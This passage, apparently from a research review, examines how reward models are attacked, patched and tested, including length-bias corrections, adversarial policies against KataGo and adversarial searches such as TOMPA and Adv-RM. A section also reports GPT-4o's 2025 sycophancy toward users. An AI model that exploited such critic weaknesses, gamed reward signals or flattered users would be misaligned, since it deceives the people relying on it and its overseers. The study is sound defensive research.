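Lamparth and colleagues tested the same length correction on the five critics from the earlier study by Fein and colleagues. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. However, a controller compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was negative after the correction for all four newer critics, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On school mathematics, the correlation within prompts was positive for all five critics after the correction.

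An example with invented scores shows how this can happen.

| Prompt | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, scores 4 | 200 words, scores 2 |
| B | 300 words, scores 5 | 400 words, scores 3 |

Across the four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero. But on both prompts the shorter response scores 2 points higher, so best-of-N sampling would always choose it.

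When the corrected critics selected responses by best-of-N, the AlpacaEval win rate fell with two critics and rose with two others. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points with one critic. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the selected responses with four of the five critics. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the comparison is partly a test of their own method.

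### A length penalty and its side effects

Even a correction of the right size may change features that nobody meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for cases in which removing one bias moves a policy along another without improving true quality. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against the Skywork Llama critic, with the reward

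critic's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. The table compares the results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
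| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

The critic's bias against hedging is a plausible explanation. At λ = 8, an expression of doubt about eight tokens long lowers the reward by 0.64 points, on top of the critic's own deduction. With the KL weight used here, β = 0.02, a 0.64-point difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by e^32 in the optimal policy. That policy would therefore drop almost every optional hedge, although 600 training steps may not be enough to reach it.

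This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that doesn't show up in response length, but weaker evidence that the policy replaced one bias with another. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which is unlikely to have caused the 15-percentage-point fall in accuracy. The policy may have answered worse because it wrote less before committing to an answer. Penalising confidence as well as length would help to separate these explanations.

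It is also unclear how much length bias the critic had to begin with. Several critics of its generation already penalised verbose solutions in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating the critic's bias, so the penalty may have created a bias towards short answers.

### When removing one bias changes another

Lamparth and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to show when such side effects occur. Suppose responses vary in length, confidence and true quality, and the critic's score is the sum of all three. In the starting policy's responses, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each feature by 1 plus the sum of its correlations with the other features in the score.

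For example, if length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence, rewarding all three features raises average confidence by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With length removed from the score, the increase is 1.0. The next table shows the same calculation for different starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence before and after the correction | Quality before and after | Type of outcome |
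|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 1.0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | No effect |

The third row resembles the training experiment. If longer responses contain more hedging and are more often correct, removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident and less accurate.

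In the fourth row, the correction makes the policy less confident, which reduces the second bias. This still counts as harmful substitution because the definition covers any increase or decrease in an untargeted bias when quality falls. The substitution in the paper's main proof is also of this kind. The label therefore doesn't always mean that a new bias has replaced the old one.

In this model, removing one bias leaves another unchanged if the two features are uncorrelated in the starting policy's responses, no matter how strongly the critic rewards them. A correction also has little effect of any kind if the policy was hardly exploiting the bias.

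The first condition holds only if β stays the same. Best-of-N sampling fixes the amount of selection instead. With three unrelated features (length, confidence and quality), best-of-16 sampling raises the average of each by 1.02. Removing length from the score increases the gains in confidence and quality to 1.25 each. Here the correction does redirect optimisation towards confidence, the remaining bias, but equally towards quality.

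Correlations alone are not enough to predict how a penalty will change a policy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. The training experiment found that a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although this correlation suggests the penalty would increase it. The two studies measured sycophancy differently and used different models, which may explain the mismatch.

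The effect of removing a bias also depends on the data used to estimate it. In a variant of the mathematical model, longer responses are better, and the score rises with length for responses of average length but falls with length for short ones. The bias estimated from responses of average length is +1.0 points per unit of length, and removing it lowers true quality by 0.10. The bias estimated from short responses is −1.4, so the correction rewards length and raises true quality by 0.14. The critic and starting policy are the same in both cases.

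### Testing a correction on the policy's own responses

The rows of the table differ only in the starting policy. The critic, the correction and the test data can be the same in every row, so any score computed on fixed test data will be the same too. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no such score can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. The proof does not show how often such scores fail to make this distinction.

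If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, one can partly solve this problem by weighting each response by e^(score/β) to estimate the outcome. But the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that are rare under the starting policy.

The more reliable test is to optimise one policy with the original critic and another with the corrected critic, then compare their responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison can distinguish the outcomes if it measures true quality and every untargeted bias, which follows almost directly from the definitions. For practical use, they recommend best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy. This version can detect substitution only among the biases it measures.

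None of the 30 surveyed works on bias correction reported all the evidence needed. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the new tests described above. Another 12 reported better responses from the optimised policy but did not measure changes in a full set of untargeted biases. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy improved.

### Choosing several corrections for each dataset

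Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, propose a method that answers some of these objections. It corrects several biases together and decides which ones to correct from the responses at hand. It edits only the last step of a critic, which computes the score as w · h plus a constant, where h is the internal representation of the response. For each feature on a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy, the method learns a direction C in which the representation changes with that feature. The edit replaces w with

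w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C.

With λ = 1, the new score does not change along C. The researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. This should prevent the more extreme reversals.

Given a new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines the edits for the highest-ranked features, without knowing which responses are better. Averaged over five critics, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench. On pairs from human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, it rose from about 33% to 51%, which is close to chance. Both tests favour critics that penalise style, so they would not reveal overcorrection.

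Liu and colleagues also tested the method as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, which gives better evidence than benchmark accuracy alone. They used one edited critic for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, each with two policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the edits reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy while response quality stayed about the same.

But the judge's three ratings don't include confidence, which changed in the experiment with the length penalty, and a general rating of quality may miss factual errors. The drop in sycophancy is surprising because Fein and colleagues found sycophancy hard to correct with linear edits, and these edits are also linear. The results may differ because the two studies estimate their directions differently and mostly use different critics. Sycophancy may also have fallen as a side effect of correcting another feature.

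Choosing edits for each dataset only partly solves the problem of a changing policy, because edits chosen using responses written before training may no longer suit the responses the policy writes later. Repeating the choice during training would address this, provided any new bias is on the list of features.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Developers can miss a well-known bias until after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

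One of these changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This resembles bias substitution, except that the developers added a reward signal instead of removing a bias. The account was an early assessment and gave no measure of how much each change had contributed.

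OpenAI had tested the trained model before release, and both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

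## Learned critics in control and board games

Programs that drive simulated cars or play board games often rely on learned critics. A planner works through possible actions, a critic scores the resulting states, and the planner picks the action with the best score. Anyone can see that a car has left the road or that a player has lost a game of Go, whereas deciding whether a response is sycophantic takes some interpretation. Researchers can check the critic's scores against what happens next or against the judgment of a user who knows the goal. Two projects, begun in 2019 and 2022, searched for errors in such critics and then retrained the critics. The second, on the Go program KataGo, also repeated the search after each repair.

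### Asking a user about imagined behaviour

A reward model for an agent normally learns from labels on what the agent has done. It therefore learns nothing about states the agent hasn't visited, and the agent must enter a dangerous state before anyone can label it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduce ReQueST, a method that instead generates imagined behaviour for the user to label.

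The first step needs no user. An agent takes random actions, and the recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) serve to train two models. A generative model learns which starting states are likely, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Together they give the probability of any trajectory τ:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

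If the states are images, another network compresses each one into a short list of numbers, which is much easier to search over than pixels. An optimiser then looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the search objective and λ controls how realistic the trajectory must be. ReQueST runs a separate search for each of four objectives:

- High predicted reward, to find false positives.
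- Low predicted reward, to find unsafe states, which are usually rare in the training data.
- Disagreement among four copies of the reward model trained with different random seeds, a signal that Adv-RM later used for text.
- Novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

The user labels each step of the resulting trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe. The researchers add these labels to the training data, retrain all four copies and search again. They repeat this until the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.

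The predicted reward of a step is the average of three fixed rewards, weighted by the probability the model gives each label. In a navigation task, for example, a good step earns 1 point, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A step that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the planner ranks it below standing still.

The first and third objectives cover different errors. A search for disagreement misses errors that all the copies share, as Adv-RM does. A search for high predicted reward can still find these errors, which the user's labels then correct.

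### Navigation and car racing

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that label every step correctly. In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. During training it started in one corner, far from the trap. In the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap.

The reward model was first trained on a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right towards the goal. It extrapolated from these and predicted even higher reward past the goal in the same direction. The first searches for high reward therefore proposed the far corner of the map, which the simulated user labelled neutral. After more rounds, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that could only label states visited during training never learned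 about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time.

The setup of this comparison strongly favours ReQueST. Each query in the navigation task was a single step to any point on the map, however far, and the researchers supplied the dynamics model instead of learning it. ReQueST could ask about the trap directly, while the first two baselines had almost no chance of reaching it. A third baseline, which asked about random points on the map, also learned the task, but more slowly. When training and testing started from the same point, ReQueST did no better than the first two baselines, and sometimes worse. Its advantage in the navigation task came mostly from asking about places that ordinary training misses. Removing the search for disagreement made the reward model less accurate, but removing the search for high reward did not.

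The second task was a car-racing video game, with images as input and a learned dynamics model. ReQueST beat all three kinds of baseline, even though the starting states were the same in training and testing. Reddy and colleagues explain that the baselines rarely left the road, so their reward models had few unsafe examples to learn from. Removing the search for low reward reduced performance the most. The search for high reward mostly produced normal driving, so this task supports looking for rare dangers more than looking for overrated behaviour.

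### What a dynamics model costs

In the car-racing game, keeping every trajectory consistent with the dynamics model worked best. When the optimiser could choose states freely, the images were often too incomprehensible for a user to label. This constraint limits the search to what the dynamics model can depict. If the exploration data contain no icy roads, the user is unlikely to see a skidding car, even if the reward model badly misjudges skidding.

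Collecting the exploration data can also be dangerous, since random actions may lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that safe human demonstrations could replace random exploration, and that one dynamics model can be reused for many later tasks.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the second option with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours, 94% of the total human time, exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Contractors spent the other 10 hours labelling generated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

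The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true rewards collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe behaviour during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and all the remaining cases were mistakes by the contractors.

It is less clear how much the search for errors contributed. Contractors first labelled 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 that the optimiser had chosen for high or low predicted reward. In tests with random subsets of these labels, performance levelled off at about 250 labels. The reward model also had a flaw that more labels of this kind would not have fixed. The contractors gave high scores for being near an apple, so the strategy with the highest predicted reward was to stand next to one without eating it. Rahtz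 and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward suddenly dropped from a high value, which usually meant that an apple had disappeared.

The approach also assumes that people can recognise danger before or when it occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is very close to an accident. People may also fail to recognise some unsafe behaviour by more capable systems.

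### A critic that predicts who will win

The rules of Go determine both the next position and the winner, so a Go program needs neither a learned dynamics model nor a user to supply labels. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The win estimate is a learned critic that predicts game results, not human preferences. KataGo trains it mainly on games against itself.

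To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly follows a promising line to a new position, scores it with a neural network (the critic), and uses the score to update its estimates of the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit, and more visits generally mean better play. If the critic gives a lost position a high chance of winning, the search will favor moves that lead to it. An opponent can exploit this by setting up such positions.

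In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to do this. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

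A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring of KataGo's stones. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, and 72% when it used ten million. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting KataGo's errors rather than by playing well.

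An error this large can persist because ordinary games rarely contain such rings. A 99% win estimate in a lost position gives a logarithmic loss of 4.6, but if such positions make up one in 100,000 training examples, they add less than 0.00005 to the average loss.

### Three defences against the cyclic attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the patched networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

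In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more thorough defence would hold. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest adversary. To see whether KataGo's convolutional design had caused the problem, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

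In the table, old attacks were available before or during the defence, and new attacks were trained against the finished network. The last column compares the total compute used to train the new adversary, including its earlier versions, with the compute used to train the network it attacked.

| Defended network | Old attacks: games won | New attacks: games won | Computing for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
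| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| | | 91% at 512 visits (gift attack) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits; 0% at 512 | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| | | 81% at 512 visits | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The May 2024 result is the clearest test of a patch. KataGo's developer had added positions from both of the December attacks to the training data, and those attacks had almost stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used for KataGo, and the adversary won 75% of games. Replaying only the December attacks would have made the patch look successful.

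The nine rounds gave more protection than the strongest adversary's win rates suggest. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits had started from an early version that did not yet use the cyclic attack. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic attack had worked well against the undefended KataGo at that level. The defence also weakened the network, which lost 66% of games to the version from before the nine rounds when both used 4,096 visits.

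The vision transformer result means this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. But it doesn't show that the attack takes little compute, because the transformer was trained much less than KataGo and the adversary used more than four times as much compute.

### Why the same weakness kept returning

All but one of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. They differed in the size of the ring, the shape of the stones inside it and the positions of nearby groups. A human player can answer nearly all of them the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. KataGo learned to handle the variations in its training data without learning this general solution.

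In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer explained why patches might fail to generalise. A ring of stones can be large or small and firmly or loosely connected, and the groups inside and outside it can be more or less close to capture. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and self-play produces too few of the resulting situations to teach the network how to handle rings in general. Once an adversary finds one or two situations that work, its training gives it little incentive to find others, so the patch teaches KataGo to handle only those.

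The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones so that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture. The network receives information about this rule, but the developer found that its estimates in these positions did not change when the rule changed. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so training did little to teach the network when it matters. This blind spot is only two or three moves deep, and extra search corrects it more easily than the cyclic one.

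### Results since 2024

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern when it attacked a decoder, a network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining on the attacks reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on normal data dropped from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker, trained from scratch on the repaired decoder, found a different main weakness, and successful attacks at the original weak point fell by 96%.

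*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Go network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. It reports that the network defends better against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable on a set of known cyclic positions. A later paper on the design, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues), reports an increase in win rate on full-sized boards from 53.6% to 60.9%. These results are encouraging, but the history of KataGo's patches suggests that the only convincing test would be to train an adversary against the new network.

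The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are also no longer the newest. By May 2024, KataGo's public training run had begun to produce larger and stronger networks, which they did not test, so today's KataGo may be harder to exploit.

### How far the Go results apply to text

The Go experiments are unusually strong evidence because the rules of the game determine whether an adversary beat KataGo, so the labels don't depend on the opinion of a second critic or a panel of judges. The researchers also attacked again after several different repairs, with enough compute that a failed attack would be evidence that a repair had worked.

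Go should also be an easier place to defend a critic than text. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, whereas an attacker can give a reward model any string to score. KataGo was already far better than any human, while reward models often score ordinary responses wrongly. More search helps the defender in Go, because KataGo searches further ahead to positions that its critic evaluates correctly, and the adversaries' win rates fall. Best-of-N sampling has no similar way to correct a reward model's errors.

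Other differences make the Go results too pessimistic as a guide to ordinary training. The adversaries trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days with the sole aim of beating one frozen program. A language model trained with a KL penalty may never reach the errors such an attacker would find. For instance, the patch to the Qwen3-30B verifier protected policies in training, though nobody had shown that it could withstand a new search.

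Success is also measured differently. A single misjudged group can lose a game of Go despite hundreds of good moves, but a patch to a reward model can be worthwhile if it makes most responses somewhat better or delays when the policy starts to exploit the critic. By that standard, some of KataGo's defences also helped, because attackers then needed more compute, or an opponent that searched less, to win.

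## How the cases compare: what counts as an error, how patches are tested, and what they miss

The table below compares the main cases by where each search looks, how it decides that a score is wrong, and how the researchers checked the repair. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRI, a case not discussed above, which searches for answers that exploit a rubric. A rubric is a weighted list of things an answer should contain and errors it should avoid, which a language model uses to score answers.

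In the last column, "ordinary pairs" means accuracy on normal test comparisons, and "policies" means the quality of outputs chosen by the changed critic or produced by policies trained with it.

| Case | What the search covers | What guides it | Source of the label | What changes | Tests of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Readable responses | Critic's score | How the policy that wrote the response was trained | New critic | Examples in similar styles, ordinary pairs, policies |
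| Adv-RM | Readable responses | Gap between two critics' scores | Second critic | New critic | Fresh attack, ordinary pairs, policies |
| TOMPA | Any sequence of tokens | Critic's score | GPT-5's answer, assumed better | Nothing | None |
| Master-RM | Near-empty answers | Triggers from a failed training run | Absence of a solution | New verifier | Held-out examples, ordinary answers, strings from another team's search |
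| APRM | Single steps in mathematics | Critic's verdict | Program that compares steps with a reference | Critic trains in turns with a generator | Human-labelled steps, policies |
| Combined training | Edited responses, added sentences | Critic's score or gradients | Original preference label | Penalties in the critic's training | Fresh attacks, ordinary pairs, policies |
| ARA | High-scoring responses | Critic's score and a detector | Rule based on the preference pair | Detector scales the reward | Detection on test examples, policies |
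| RewardExplainer | Descriptions of biases | Score changes after rewriting | Preference labels and a check by GPT-4o | Fine-tuned critic | Bias benchmarks, ordinary pairs |
| Linear correction | Biases on a fixed list | Contrasting examples | Known answers | One direction removed from the critic's representation | Bias tests, ordinary pairs, best-of-N in a later study |
| RRI | Answers that exploit a rubric | The rubric | The model's own honest answer, assumed better | Rewritten rubric | Fresh attack, policies |
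| ReQueST | Simulated behaviour | Predicted reward, disagreement, novelty | A user | Retrained critics | Held-out states, the agent's behaviour |
| KataGo | Go positions | Game results | Rules of Go | Critic trains on the positions found | Replay, fresh attacks, playing strength |

### Errors that the judge shares

A failure example is a disagreement between the critic and the reference judge, so a search misses every case in which both are wrong in the same way. If the critic picks the wrong response in 10% of comparisons, the judge does so in 8%, and both do so in 5%, the search misses half of the critic's errors.

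| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic right | 87% | 3% |
| Critic wrong | 5% | 5% |

The search can find the 8% of comparisons on which the critic and the judge disagree. These consist of 5% of all comparisons, where the critic is wrong and the patch would correct it, and 3%, where the critic is right and the patch would teach it the judge's mistake. The other half of the critic's errors, also 5% of all comparisons, never appear in the patch because the judge makes the same errors. Even a patch that made the critic agree with the judge everywhere would only reduce its error rate from 10% to 8%.

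If the judge's errors were independent of the critic's, the search could find more of the critic's errors. With the same error rates, both would be wrong on only 0.8% of comparisons, so the search could find 9.2 of the critic's 10 percentage points of error. But the patch would also include 7.2 points of wrong labels, which would make up 44% of it, compared with 38% before. A developer therefore needs a judge that is accurate as well as independent.

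People can judge any text they understand, but they can pass their own errors on to the critic, as the contractors in the apple-collecting task did.

Stronger models cost less than people and can judge many more examples, but they may miss the same flaws as the critic. Pathmanathan and Huang checked REFORM's search results with both Gemini and GPT-4 to avoid depending on one model's biases, which helps only where the two models make different errors. A second reward model has the same limitation, and in Adv-RM it also steers the search away from responses that both critics overrate.

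RRI judges a rubric by comparing how it scores two answers. One language model writes a task and a rubric, using passages from medical references. An adversary then writes an exploit, which is a useless answer meant to satisfy as many criteria as possible, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the exploit. Otherwise, the model proposes new criteria. It keeps a criterion that rewards something only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a criterion that penalises something only if the reverse is true.

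Suppose the task is to recommend a painkiller to someone with kidney disease, and neither answer warns about the kidneys. A criterion that rewards this warning would improve the rubric, but the repair step would reject it because the honest answer lacks the warning. If both answers gave the same dangerous dose, the repair step would also reject a criterion that penalised the dose. The original rubric may still cover these points, since the model writes it from medical references.

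Dai and colleagues report that nearly 99% of the generated tasks had rubrics that could be exploited. That figure depends on the 0.20 margin, because a rubric counts as exploitable even if the exploit scores 0.15 lower than the honest answer.

Final answers in mathematics and the results of Go games give more reliable labels, but no similar check exists for advice, essays or most other text that reward models score.

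### Five ways to test a patch

Replaying the old failure examples checks whether the critic has learned the cases it was trained on. A critic can pass by memorising them, so passing is only weak evidence that it will avoid other errors, as the repeated attacks on KataGo showed.

Held-out examples from the same search are a better test. The critic cannot have memorised them, so success shows that it has learned something about that type of error. Tamber and colleagues, for example, split the sentences they insert into responses into a training set and a test set. The tests of Master-RM and REFORM provide similar evidence.

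Additional training of any kind may also improve scores on such a test. To check for this, He and colleagues fine-tuned each critic on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows the results on RewardHackBench, which tests whether critics resist common forms of reward hacking.

| Critic | Original | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
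| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60–71% of the improvement. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from finding and correcting biases. The targeted pairs mattered more on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs accounted for 32% of FsfairX's gain and 19% of RM-Mistral's.

A fresh attack is a new search for errors in the patched critic. It can find errors that the patch missed or created, which no fixed set of examples can do. The idea comes from research on classifiers, where an attack designed for the particular defence under test is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. So even a fresh attack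 can give false reassurance if it is poorly designed or stops too early.

The tests of Adv-RM, Tamber's combined training, RRI and KataGo all used fresh attacks. In RRI the attack is also part of the repair, because a rewritten rubric is adopted only if a new exploit has a smaller lead over the honest answer. After at most two rounds, every task enters the training data, including those whose rubric the adversary can still exploit. Dai and colleagues argue that each rubric is still better than the original and that keeping all the tasks preserves variety. AdvJudge-Zero was a weaker test of Master-RM because it had targeted other models.

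Accuracy on ordinary pairs shows whether a patch has damaged the critic's normal judgments, but not whether the patch worked, because ordinary pairs rarely contain the errors it targets. In He and colleagues' experiment, RM-Mistral's accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, fell from 63.5% to 62.2% after training on the targeted pairs. It fell to 61.6% after training on ordinary pairs, so the loss probably came from further training in general.

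A test can also check for a specific overcorrection. *ARES* (2026), which repairs a policy and its reward model together, includes a set of harmless prompts that an overcautious model would refuse. It uses other sets to test safety against unfamiliar styles of attack and general instruction-following. REFORM measured how harmful its policies' outputs were. A policy that refused everything would have done well on that measure, but a set of harmless prompts would have exposed it.

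Developers usually care most about the quality of a policy trained on the patched critic, and most of the cases in the table measured it in some form. But a good result may mean only that this policy, with this amount of training, didn't reach the remaining errors. The result also depends on the judges used to score the outputs, which in Adv-RM's case included a reward model that Adv-RM's own attacker had fooled.

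RRI's test is more independent because doctors wrote its tasks and rubrics. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with RRI scored 10.9 points higher than one trained on tasks and rubrics from a fixed prompt. Most of that gain did not require the adversary. RRI also rewrites its instructions for generating tasks and rubrics during training, and adding the adversary to a version that already did this raised the score by 2.7 points.

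### What no successful attacks can prove

Suppose a fresh attack fails on all 128 test prompts. If its true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^128. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) = 0.023.

With 95% confidence, the success rate is therefore below about 2.3%. For n failures and no successes, this upper bound is approximately 3/n. The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample and that the outcomes are independent.

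In a simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, one baseline, StyleAdv, rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose and never succeeded on 128 prompts. The paper reports a success rate of 0% with a standard error of 0.00. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), always gives zero when the observed rate is zero, even after a single attempt. An upper limit of 2.3% on the success rate would have been more informative.

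That limit applies only to the attack that produced it. The table pairs each of three searches that never succeeded with another that succeeded against the same or a similarly patched critic.

| Search with no successes | Attempts | Upper limit on its success rate | Success rate of another search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary against patched KataGo | 50 | 5.8% | 47% after further training |
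| StyleAdv against Adv-RM's simulated target | 128 | 2.3% | 100% with Adv-RM |
| Random tokens against the Skywork Llama critic | 800 | 0.4% | 98% with TOMPA |

More attempts with random tokens would have lowered the limit further without revealing the weakness that TOMPA found. The retrained Go adversary succeeded even when KataGo used many more visits per move than the lowest number that had stopped the original adversary.

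The limit also depends on the judge's accuracy, because any successful attack the judge misses is counted as a failure. When Adv-RM attacked NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter critic, Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the attacks and people confirmed 83%, so Llama 405B found roughly 29% as many successes as people did. If Llama 405B found none in 128 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 8% (2.3% divided by 0.29). Bukharin and colleagues judged attacks on their patched critics with DeepSeek-R1, which had confirmed 71% of the attacks on the NVIDIA critic. Adjusting for its misses would raise the limit only to 2.7%.

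All 128 responses also usually come from one trained attacker, so the calculation estimates how often that attacker succeeds on new prompts, not how likely a new training run is to find a different weakness. Only one training run has tested the latter, and one failure is consistent with a success rate of up to 95%. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 failed training runs, each from a different random seed. Few research groups would have enough compute for this, since one Adv-RM attacker takes 192 GPU-hours.

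### What patches miss

Some errors are missed because the search cannot reach them. TOMPA covers far more kinds of text than REFORM or Adv-RM, but its results still depend on how it maps the attacker's tokens to the critic's. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, another version of the TOMPA paper, adds experiments in which the mapping is a random permutation of the critic's own vocabulary. Against the Skywork Llama critic, all 800 of these attacks scored higher than GPT-5's answers. Their mean score was 43.8, compared with 33.6 for the original mapping.

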